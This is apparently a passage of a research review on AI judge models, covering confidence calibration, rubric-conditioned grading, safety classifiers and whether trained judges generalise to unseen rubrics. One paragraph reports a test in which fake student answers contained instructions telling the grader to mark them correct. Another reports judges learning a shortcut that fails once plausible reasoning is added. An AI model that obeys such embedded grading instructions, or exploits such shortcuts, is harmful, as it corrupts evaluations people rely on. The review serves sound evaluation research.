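DeepSeek-R1 also had a low ECE with token probabilities, while GPT-4.1's probabilities averaged about 98%. So reasoning before the verdict doesn't always make a model nearly certain, and a model can be nearly certain without reasoning at length.

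The weakest judges' figures should be read with caution. Mistral-Nemo scored 20%, although guessing between two answers would be right half the time, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If they counted missing or unreadable verdicts as wrong, for example, ECE would partly measure failures to follow the output format. JudgeBench is also deliberately hard, so judges should look less overconfident on ordinary answers, where they are right more often.

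Tian and colleagues propose a remedy called LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which one model reads the verdicts, stated confidences and explanations of several judges, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3%, and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06.

Much of that improvement comes from having several judges. A simple majority vote had 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.11. A vote that gave more weight to judges with clearer confidence had 81.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08, and only two of the twelve models tested as fusers had a lower ECE. DeepSeek-R1's ECE rose from 0.12 as a single judge to 0.21 as a fuser, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.39 to 0.44. A user would therefore need labelled cases to choose a fuser.

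### Confidence when the judge has a rubric

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B school science answers to grade, along with the question, grading guidelines and a reference answer. They didn't train the model. It agreed with the human label on 76% of answers when choosing between correct and incorrect, and on 57% when choosing among five labels. Kappa was 0.51 with two labels and 0.34 with five.

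They ran the judge ten times on each answer and accepted its grade only if enough of the runs agreed.

| Labels | Agreement required | Answers graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | More than 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | More than 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | More than 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | More than 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Deng and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of answers graded. They don't report calibration, but it can be roughly checked from the table. With ten runs, a threshold of 95% requires all ten to agree, so the confidence is 100%. Those unanimous grades were right 81.1% of the time with two labels and 64.1% with five. They alone contribute 0.856 × 0.189 = 0.16 to ECE with two labels and 0.540 × 0.359 = 0.19 with five. So even with both a rubric and a reference answer, the judge was substantially overconfident.

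Disagreement between repeated runs did help identify some doubtful grades. Based on the same figures, with two labels, grades on which six to nine runs agreed were right only about 52% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. But these made up 13% of the answers, and most of the judge's errors were among the unanimous grades.

The same study tested whether small changes to an answer altered the grade. Paraphrasing made little difference, but automatic synonym substitution lowered accuracy the most, partly because it sometimes changed the meaning. The judge also rejected over 90% of fake answers, including instructions to mark the answer correct. In one kind of failure, the student's answer was just the word "solution", and the judge filled in a correct explanation from the reference answer. A judge could be very confident in such a mistake, because the explanation it is grading is correct.

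### Rubric scores as probabilities

A rubric score can serve as a confidence estimate if it predicts success. In *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program that uses several software tools, such as one for booking hotels. The same model then writes a rubric for the task from the tools' documentation, scores the program from 1 to 10, and revises it if necessary. Only a program that meets every requirement should get a 10.

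LeVine and colleagues divided each score by 10, treated the result as the probability that the program would give the right output, and ran the program to check.

| Judge | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.106 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.115 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.165 | 0.795 |

These figures are fairly good for scores that nobody designed as probabilities, and they are measured against actual outcomes rather than another model's opinion. The AUROC is better evidence than the low ECE, because a judge that always gives the same confidence can also have a low ECE. With GPT-4.1, about 85% of the finished programs succeeded, so predicting 85% for every one of them would give an ECE close to 0.

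The score's reliability also depended on how the programs were produced. Gemma's AUROC was 0.795 on programs it had revised in response to its own feedback, but 0.700 on programs it had generated separately. The scores also depend on the accuracy of the documentation behind the rubric. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the tools' parameter names in the documentation with wrong ones, the rubric required the wrong names, so a program could get a 10 because it used them. The system changed correct programs to match the rubric, and success fell to 42%, compared with 60% for a model that wrote its program once without a rubric.

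### Judges that return only probabilities

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that read an answer and a rubric and return a probability for each permitted verdict. Neither model writes any text, so no written reasoning can settle the verdict before the model gives its probabilities.

On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical conversations, Jev's ECE was between 0.056 and 0.096. The Decider's was 0.084 on chemistry and 0.148 on the medical conversations, where it was overconfident. These ECEs are much lower than most of those on JudgeBench, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics or the lack of text caused the improvement.

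On criteria with more than two levels, the study measured only whether confidence helped to find errors. On six sets of dialogues and other texts, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev and from 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider. On essays by English learners, confidence didn't help, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Jev matched the human label on only 13.4% of the essay scores, mostly because it scored too low. This left few correct verdicts that could be told apart from the wrong ones by confidence. That can't explain the Decider's result, since the Decider was right 47.1% of the time. The labels may be part of the problem. Nearly half of them were averages exactly halfway between two levels, so which verdict counted as correct depended on the rounding rule.

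One way to use confidence is to accept the cheap model's confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. In most cases this matched the best language-model judge at less than half the cost. But it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight.

The judges often made the same mistakes. The study took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven sets and found that three language-model judges had given the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly when both are confident.

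Confidence can also help when combining criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) prompts the judge about each criterion several times, with different wording, and combines the answers by vote. It then uses a method called conformal calibration to give less weight to criteria on which the judge is uncertain. Voting alone improved results by up to 3.9% on one dataset, and adding the weights improved them further on every dataset. These performance gains don't show that the judge's confidence matches its accuracy.

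### A small judge trained with reference answers

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge with only 210 million parameters to read a question, an answer and a reference answer, and return the probability that the answer is correct. Another model, Nemotron-Super, labeled the training data of about a million examples. People agreed with 97.5% of the labels in a sample of 3,212 annotations.

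The judge's accuracy was 97.7% on multiple-choice questions, 93.9% on maths and 89.2% on questions about a passage. A plot of its probabilities against its accuracy already showed reasonable calibration. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every probability by the same number $T$:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

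With $T = 1.75$, a probability of 95% becomes 84%, and one of 99% becomes 93%. The adjusted probabilities lay almost exactly on the line of perfect calibration, though the paper gives no ECE.

There are good reasons to expect the judge's confidence to match how often it is right. It was trained with binary cross-entropy on the verdict itself, which rewards probabilities that match how often the verdict is right, and it writes no reasoning that could settle the verdict before it gives a probability. Skipping the reasoning may not reduce accuracy much on such tasks, because the larger language-model judges in the same study were no more accurate when they reasoned first.

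But this judge only decides whether an answer matches a reference, on tasks that have definite answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about a judge assessing tone or formality by a user's rubric. The study also can't show how much of the calibration is due to the reference, because it didn't include a test without one. Removing the question from the input lowered accuracy on passage questions from 89.2% to 84.2% and made no difference on maths.

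### Does the rubric or reference improve calibration?

A limited search found no experiment that measures ECE or the Brier score for the same judge with and without a rubric, with and without a reference answer, or before and after training to follow rubrics. Unless the search missed one, there is no direct evidence on whether rubrics, reference answers or this training improve a judge's confidence calibration.

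Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision training roughly halved the ECE of their maths judge, but that judge did not use a rubric. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) measures ECE and the Brier score for models that grade students' short answers, and relates calibration to features of the rubrics, questions and answers. Its regression can show which rubrics go with better calibration, but it compares different rubrics, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having one.

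LeVine and colleagues compared the same models with and without a rubric, but not on calibration. Each model wrote five programs and picked the one it rated highest.

| Model | Success without a rubric | Success with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51% | 51% |
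| Gemma-4-26B | 53% | 50% |

For the four OpenAI models, ratings based on a rubric were clearly better at picking out working programs. This suggests a rubric can make a judge's scores more informative, but the rubric didn't help the two smaller open models, which are closer to the kind developers usually train as judges.

A good rubric would probably lower ECE by making the judge more accurate, even if its reported confidence didn't change. On *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Flash was right 58.0% of the time with its own rubrics and 85.3% with human ones. If it had always reported 97% confidence, its ECE would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.12, but the confidence still would not help find the remaining errors. An experiment therefore needs to report AUROC or a similar metric along with ECE.

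A bad rubric could do the opposite. With one model-written checklist, Asgari and colleagues' judge rejected nearly every correct report. Clear but mistaken checks are easy to apply consistently, so repeated runs would probably have agreed on those wrong verdicts. A wrong reference answer could have the same effect on a judge that follows it. In both cases, the judge's confidence would reflect how clearly the answer meets or fails the standard, and the judge has no way to express doubt about the standard.

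### Training a model to predict its own scores

If a judge's confidence is poor, one remedy is to reward better confidence in training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, do something similar for a model that grades its own answers. The model writes an answer, then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 will give it for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Part of its reward depends on the average error of those predictions:

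$$c = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{9}\right)^2$$

The model earns 0.79 for an average error of 1 point and 0.31 for one of 4 points. Squaring penalizes large errors more, so the model gains less from always predicting a mid-range score.

This reinforcement learning alternates with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-5.4's actual scores replace the model's predictions. The loss covers only the score tokens, so this step trains the predictions without directly training the answers. The researchers also balance the examples so that rare high and low scores appear often enough.

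With 160 different prompts, the average value of $c$ for a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on one test set. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The improvement also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring, so the model hadn't only learned to do well under GPT-5.4's scoring.

The paper calls $c$ calibration, but $c$ measures whether one model's scores match another's, which is closer to score calibration. It doesn't give the probability that a verdict is right. Without human labels, the trained model could also share all of GPT-5.4's biases. Still, the low data requirement is encouraging. The same kind of training could use human verdicts as its target, with a Brier-type reward for the stated confidence.

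### Recalibration on a new task

A simpler remedy is to adjust the confidence scores without changing the judge, as temperature scaling does. Fitting the adjustment requires labelled cases, so each new task needs its own unless an adjustment fitted on an old task also works there.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested this on eight kinds of task, including maths, summaries, code and yes-or-no questions. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters stated the probability that an answer was correct. For each judge, the researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, covering every ordered pair of tasks, for a total of 448 transfers. They tried both temperature scaling and Platt scaling, the correction with two fitted numbers that Agnihotri and Kapoor used.

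| Correction | Labels from the new task | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling from one other task | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other task | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other tasks | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from the new task | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling from the new task | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |

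Confidence corrections fitted on one task carry over to other tasks to some extent. Temperature scaling fitted on a single other task improved calibration in most cases, but Platt scaling made it worse in about a third of transfers. Platt scaling can shift all the confidences up or down to match how often answers were correct on the old task, and that shift may be wrong for the new one.

However, the improvements are smaller than they look. A judge that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25. The uncorrected judges scored much worse than that, and the best correction scored barely better. Dividing log-odds by a large $T$ moves every confidence towards 50%, and much of the benefit may come from that alone. It can't make the confidence better at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, and the average AUROC was only 0.61 before and after.

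Platt scaling fitted on another task made the judges' calibration worse, and it hurt the stronger judge more. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232 (lower is better). Platt scaling from the other task raised the smaller judges' average by 0.018 and Claude's score by 0.052. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new task instead lowered both to about 0.18, which is clearly better than always saying 50%.

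It's also hard to predict when a borrowed correction will fail. The harm from Platt scaling correlated only weakly with how much the share of correct answers differed between the two tasks. The correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Each task had only 40 answers, so the results for individual transfers are noisy.

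The study varied the task rather than the rubric. A new rubric can also change how often a judge is right, so the judge's confidence probably needs checking again for each one. Sixteen pass-or-fail labels for each of 20 rubrics would total 320, far fewer than the 2,000 human scores in the earlier estimate for score calibration. With only 16 labels per rubric, some corrections would still make the confidence worse.

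## Can trained judges apply criteria they have not seen?

A rubric that a shop writes for itself will almost certainly be missing from the judge's training data, so a trained judge's usefulness depends on how well it grades with unseen rubrics. An unseen rubric may differ from the training data by only a reworded sentence, or it may set a standard that contradicts that data. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from the smallest change to the largest, for a judge that has learned to score shop replies for formality and accuracy.

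| What changes | Example | Could a judge that ignores the rubric do well? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Formal enough for a business letter" becomes "suitable in tone for official correspondence" | Yes, because the right verdicts stay the same |
| Criterion | The judge has to grade shop replies for empathy | Often, if good replies tend to be good in every way |
| Domain | The judge has to grade medical advice or news summaries | Often, for the same reason |
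| Grading format | The judge has to choose between two replies instead of scoring one | Often, for the same reason |
| Direction of preference | The rubric gives the most casual reply a 5 | No, because the right verdicts are reversed |

The order is only approximate, since a judge might follow a reversed rubric about shop replies and still fail on medical advice.

### The same criterion in different words

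In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested reworded rubrics on judges that label a chatbot's response safe or unsafe. They used 520 human-labelled responses on financial risks such as fraud and money laundering, and gave each judge three rubrics in turn. With one rubric, the judge decides whether the response carries out a specific harmful behaviour; with another, whether it breaks a stated policy; and with the third, whether it helps an attacker reach a malicious financial goal. Each response has the same correct label under all three.

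Their own judge has 12 billion parameters. Its training data included about 28,000 examples with fixed rubrics and 27,000 with varied rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for individual responses. One version trained on both kinds from the start. Another trained only on fixed rubrics for the first two of ten passes through the data, and then the share of varied rubrics rose by ten percentage points per pass, up to 80%.

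| Judge | Harmful behaviour | Stated policy | Financial goal | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics only | 93.16% | 91.72% | 92.37% | 1.44 |
| Both kinds from the start | 92.84% | 89.84% | 89.24% | 3.60 |
| Varied rubrics phased in | 94.23% | 94.12% | 94.88% | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 92.69% | 92.23% | 94.62% | 2.39 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.00% | 59.62% | 84.23% | 24.61 |

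Llama Guard 3's large swings are expected, because it is a safety classifier with a fixed list of harms. The more surprising result is that adding varied rubrics from the start made the judge less stable. Lim and colleagues attribute this to noise in these rubrics, and say the judge needs a reliable foundation before it can learn from them. Another possible cause is that the rubrics' wording may hint at the verdict, since GPT-4.1 saw the correct label and wrote each rubric to justify it. The researchers kept a rubric only if a second judge could recover the label with it, but this check wouldn't remove such hints.

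Phasing in the varied rubrics improved accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points over fixed rubrics alone. The evidence that it improved stability is weaker. The difference between ranges of 1.44 and 0.76 is three or four responses out of 520, and the range in the share of unsafe responses caught barely changed, from 3.10 to 2.86. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays the same, since a judge that makes 30 errors under each of two rubrics could give different verdicts on as many as 60 responses. A judge that ignored the rubric would look perfectly stable, as it would in any rewording test.

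General-purpose judges can be quite sensitive to wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with 12 prompts that all defined harm the same way. The prompts differed in phrasing, in whether they told the judge to assess each claim separately, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. The judge assessed six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, a swing of 24.2 points. Phrasing alone moved that figure by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's figure moved by only 2.1 points.

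Most of this sensitivity seems to come from copyright requests, where the share of responses labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points. It varied by at most 5.4 points in every other category. The prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables harmful behaviour, which is hard to apply to a page of song lyrics, for example. A clearer criterion might therefore have helped more than a better-phrased prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so we don't know which prompt gave the most accurate results. RULERS' fixed checklist reduced this kind of instability in essay scores.

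### New criteria written the same way

PROMETHEUS did as well on new criteria as on familiar ones. Kim and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version's scores correlated with the targets at 0.861 on seen rubrics and 0.860 on 50 unseen ones. But GPT-4 produced the unseen cases in the same way as the training data, so little apart from the criteria was new. However, the unseen rubrics are described as hand-crafted in one of the paper's tables. Even the 7-billion-parameter version without a rubric reached 0.745.

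A model doesn't need much skill with language to do well on this test either. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, trained a classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge on PROMETHEUS's data. It reached 0.835 on seen rubrics and 0.813 on unseen ones, compared with 0.864 and 0.869 in their own run of PROMETHEUS. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens. A response and a reference answer of about 200 tokens each would leave little room for the instruction and the rubric, so the classifier may often have scored responses without reading the whole input.

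Huang and colleagues also trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data, one that writes its verdict and one that only returns a number. The scores of these two models and the small classifier correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only at about 0.83 with the targets. If their errors had been independent, we'd expect the models to correlate with one another at roughly 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69, so they must have made many of the same errors. These shared errors more likely come from patterns all three models learned from the training data than from mistakes in the targets that all three avoided, because GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with the targets (0.74) than with the three models' scores (about 0.63).

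Safety developers revise their policies often, so judges that can apply new criteria would be useful to them. A conventional safety classifier learns from labelled examples without being given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that instead read a policy at run time, reason about it, and then classify the content. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to match human experts' judgments under written policies.

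OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models with several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy.

| Model | Correct on all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
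| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1% |

These scores look low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and 32.5% would mean about 80%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the real accuracy per policy is unknown.

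The gain of 11 to 14 points over the base models is large, but it may not carry over to new policies. OpenAI says that reasoning helps the models with newly written policies, but neither document compares the models' performance on policies used in training with their performance on new ones. On ToxicChat, a public dataset of chatbot queries, OpenAI used a short policy adapted by hand from its internal ones, and F1 rose by only 2.6 and 4.0 points. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

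Developers can build training data that makes a policy hard to ignore. As argued earlier, a dataset with one rubric per instruction lets a judge guess the rubric from the instruction. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same content opposite labels under different policies, so a judge can't get the labels right by memorising the content. Across seven kinds of harm, including hate speech and drug sales, the paper's 9-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as general models about a hundred times its size.

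*Shieldstral* (2026) does something similar with about 4.4 million examples. A model rewrites a harmless text so that it belongs to one category of harm. The training data then pairs the new text with a "yes" for that category and a "no" for a neighbouring one. An advert for stolen bank cards might get a "yes" for financial fraud and a "no" for identity theft. This should teach a judge to read category definitions closely. It is less clear that it would help with a rubric for empathy, where the judge has to decide how empathetic a reply is.

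### New kinds of questions and answers

PROMETHEUS did much worse on benchmarks that weren't generated with GPT-4 in the same way as its training data. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained another judge from the same base model on FLASK's 12 broad rubrics. The table gives correlations with GPT-4's scores, except on Feedback Bench, where it gives correlations with the scores that GPT-4 was told to aim for.

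| Benchmark | PROMETHEUS 13B | Judge trained on 12 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | 0.861 | 0.482 |
| Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | 0.860 | 0.454 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.466 | 0.307 |
| MT-Bench | 0.473 | 0.417 |
| FLASK | 0.467 | 0.517 |

The outside benchmarks differ from Feedback Bench in that real chat models wrote the answers, people wrote the rubrics, and many prompts are much shorter, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference in prompts explains the drop.

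Part of the drop may also come from how the scores are spread. Feedback Bench has equal numbers of each score from 1 to 5, while real answers tend to get similar, high scores, which lowers the correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a judge's score is the correct score plus a random error. Evenly spread scores have a variance of 2, so a correlation of 0.86 implies an error variance of about 0.70. If the spread of correct scores were half as wide, their variance would be 0.5, and the correlation would be

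$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.70}} \approx 0.64$$

A narrower spread could therefore explain much of the drop, though probably not all of it. GPT-4's scores were consistent enough to predict, since scores from repeated runs correlated at between 0.84 and 0.95.

The correlation of 0.897 with human graders is based on only 45 responses and leaves out coding and maths, so it may not contradict these results, even though some of the responses came from Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench.

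The judge trained on 12 rubrics beat PROMETHEUS only on FLASK, whose data it had trained on. Kim and colleagues take its weaker results elsewhere as evidence that a judge needs to train on a wide range of rubrics. Tests against human preferences are better evidence for this than the large gaps on Feedback Bench, which resembles PROMETHEUS's training data. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, PROMETHEUS was right 79.2% of the time and the other judge 67.4%. On human comparisons from MT-Bench, the figures were 57.7% and 46.9%. The two judges also trained on different numbers of examples and on answers from different models, so the number of rubrics may explain only part of the gap.

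Huang and colleagues tested whether trained judges could switch to a specific criterion in a new domain. They used three sets of factuality questions from HaluEval and one set of toxic chatbot queries. PROMETHEUS graded each set with its original prompt and then with a prompt adapted to the criterion.

| Test | PROMETHEUS 7B, original prompt | PROMETHEUS 7B, matching criterion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
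| Factual errors in answers | 48.9% | 47.9% | 72.5% |
| Factual errors in summaries | 46.6% | 44.5% | 72.0% |
| Factual errors in dialogue | 53.4% | 51.0% | 84.5% |
| Toxicity | 81.2% | 77.1% | 94.5% |

The matching criterion made PROMETHEUS slightly worse on all four. Huang and colleagues conclude that training had turned the judges into single-task classifiers that could no longer follow general instructions.

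That conclusion is probably too broad. PROMETHEUS gives scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers had to pick a cut-off to turn them into yes-or-no verdicts, so the test changed the format as well as the criterion and the domain. In the same experiment, the adapted prompt did improve Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers, from 71.8% to 86.9%. Auto-J could evidently use a criterion in its prompt, even if its training gave it no reason to read one. PROMETHEUS 2 also gained almost 30 points when given the criterion in a test by Pitis and colleagues on contrast data.

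In the later R3 paper, Anugraha and colleagues argue that all their tests measure generalisation, because each example has its own rubric and no rubric appears in both the training and test data. But without seen rubrics to compare with, they can't measure how much accuracy judges lose on unseen ones. The tests may also measure less generalisation than they claim, because most of R3's rubrics come from templates. A test rubric can have new wording but the same criteria as thousands of training rubrics.

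R3 works on a much wider range of tasks than PROMETHEUS 2. The 14-billion-parameter version was right on 92.1% of BBH's reasoning problems and 94.8% of the science questions in MMLU-STEM, compared with 54.0% and 56.5% for PROMETHEUS 2. But R3's base model scored almost as high, so most of this range didn't come from R3's training. PROMETHEUS 2 had also never been trained on yes-or-no verdicts.

The exception was Feedback Bench, where PROMETHEUS 2's rank correlation of 0.79 was the highest of any model Anugraha and colleagues tested. R3 scored 0.72 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.62, although GPT-5 mini was far better than PROMETHEUS 2 at the reasoning problems. A model can apparently be a much better judge in general and still do worse on this benchmark, which is another reason to doubt that PROMETHEUS's 0.860 shows a general skill with new rubrics.

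### New questions and newer models

A judge may have to grade answers from models that didn't exist when it was trained. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with difficult maths problems. They sorted the models that answered the problems into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of them, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model.

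Three base models were each trained in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a combination of the two. DPO teaches a model to favour a correct evaluation over an incorrect one. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Some of that loss may occur because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Singh and colleagues trained new judges on the newer answers and compared them with the old judges on the same test. The new judges did better in every case, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 4.0 to 7.6 points when the training included DPO. They also did nearly as well as the old judges on older answers, with differences from −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a developer who retrains a judge on current models' answers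 loses little performance on older ones.

Judges lost more accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The researchers compared new answers to questions from the training data with answers to questions the judge had never seen. Accuracy on the unseen questions was lower in 17 of 18 cases, by up to 10.2 points. The largest of the three models usually lost the most, perhaps because it had memorised more of the solutions. In all these tests, the criterion was whether the answer was correct. A judge that also faced a new criterion might lose more, but the study didn't test this.

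### A new grading format

A judge trained to score single answers may be unable to compare two, even though comparing them needs no new knowledge. Huang and colleagues ran several judges on one another's tests. PandaLM and JudgeLM had been trained to compare answers, while Auto-J had been trained both to compare and to score them.

| Judge | Choosing the better answer (JudgeLM's test) | Scoring one answer (Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics) |
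|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 0.591 |
| PROMETHEUS 13B | 24.6% | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 0.743 |

PROMETHEUS's accuracy of 24.6% is so low that the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. When the researchers had it score the two answers separately and compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2%. Huang and colleagues also told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but both kept to the output format they had learned.

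Each of these tests resembles one judge's training data, so the columns differ in more than format. Still, the judges trained only to compare were much worse at scoring than Auto-J, which was trained to do both.

Training on one format doesn't always have this effect. Anugraha and colleagues trained versions of their 14-billion-parameter judge on a single format and tested them on comparisons.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
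|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| Single-answer scores only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Yes-or-no verdicts only | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| Comparisons only | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| All three formats | 83.5% | 90.2% |

The judges that were not trained to compare answers kept nearly all of the base model's ability to do so, but training on the other formats did not improve it. R3's base model is much stronger than those of the older judges, and these versions were trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added weights. Either could explain why R3 lost less of this ability. A developer who knows which formats users will need can include all of them in training, as PROMETHEUS 2 and R3 do.

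### A rubric that reverses the usual preference

Pitis and colleagues came closest to testing whether trained judges can apply unseen criteria when they instructed judges to prefer bad answers. Their own judge mostly followed the instruction, but PROMETHEUS 2 mostly did not. The test used one general instruction rather than a detailed rubric.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict when a criterion is reversed. The study used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, each with yes-or-no criteria written by doctors, and a model rewrote individual criteria to mean the opposite. A general-purpose judge, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, then graded the same answer under both versions. It changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answer and 32.2% when Llama had.

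These rates are very low. A judge that passed 10% of cases at random would change its verdict 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Some unchanged verdicts may be right, though, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, which should have removed some of these cases but perhaps not all.

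The judge also did poorly on ordinary criteria. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to fail it. The judge's verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. So its failure on reversed criteria may come from weak grading in general, and doesn't necessarily show that it defaults to its usual preference.

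A stricter version would be easy to run on a trained judge. Reversing the five score descriptions in a PROMETHEUS rubric, so that the description of a 1 becomes the description of a 5, changes every correct score $s$ to $6 - s$ without any regrading. The reference answer also has to change, but Feedback Bench has a response written for every score, so the one that used to earn a 1 can serve as the new example of a 5. A judge that follows the rubric should keep its correlation of 0.86 with the correct scores, while one that ignores both the rubric and the reference should get −0.86. A limited search found no published test of this kind on a judge trained to follow rubrics.

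### Shortcuts that an ordinary test would miss

Bagaria and colleagues also found that the judge's verdict can be predicted from the rubric alone. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the judge would pass an answer, and showed it only the criterion. It scored above 0.5 on the usual measures, and in some cases above 0.8, even after they corrected for unequal numbers of passes and fails. Results were similar on a set of rubrics for research questions.

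This doesn't prove that the judge was using a shortcut. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. An answer is more likely to fail "names a second-line drug and its exact starting dose" than "is polite", so the criterion alone would partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would be more informative. If the criterion predicted the judge's verdicts much better than it predicted people's, the judge would probably be relying on the criterion's wording.

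The clearest example of a learned shortcut comes from judges that look for mistakes in an AI agent's work. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 records of an agent playing a text-based game. Each record has 30 steps, including one error that the benchmark's designers inserted for the judge to find. The designers' method also caused the agent's written reasoning to stop right after the error in all but one record. Picking the last step that contained any reasoning would therefore find the error 99.7% of the time, without reading the text.

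Xu and Gao trained judges with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on these records. The trained judges were 99.7% to 100% accurate on new records, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error. Accuracy fell by 98 to 99 percentage points for the smaller judges and 31 to 36 for the larger ones, but by at most 9 for general-purpose judges. The original test couldn't have revealed this problem because its records came from the same source as the training records.

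These judges had no rubric, but a judge given a rubric could fail the same way if its training data contained a similar cue. The larger judges' results show that a shortcut doesn't have to replace all of a judge's skill. After the change, they were still right about 64% to 69% of the time, better than GPT-4.1, although they may have relied partly on other cues.

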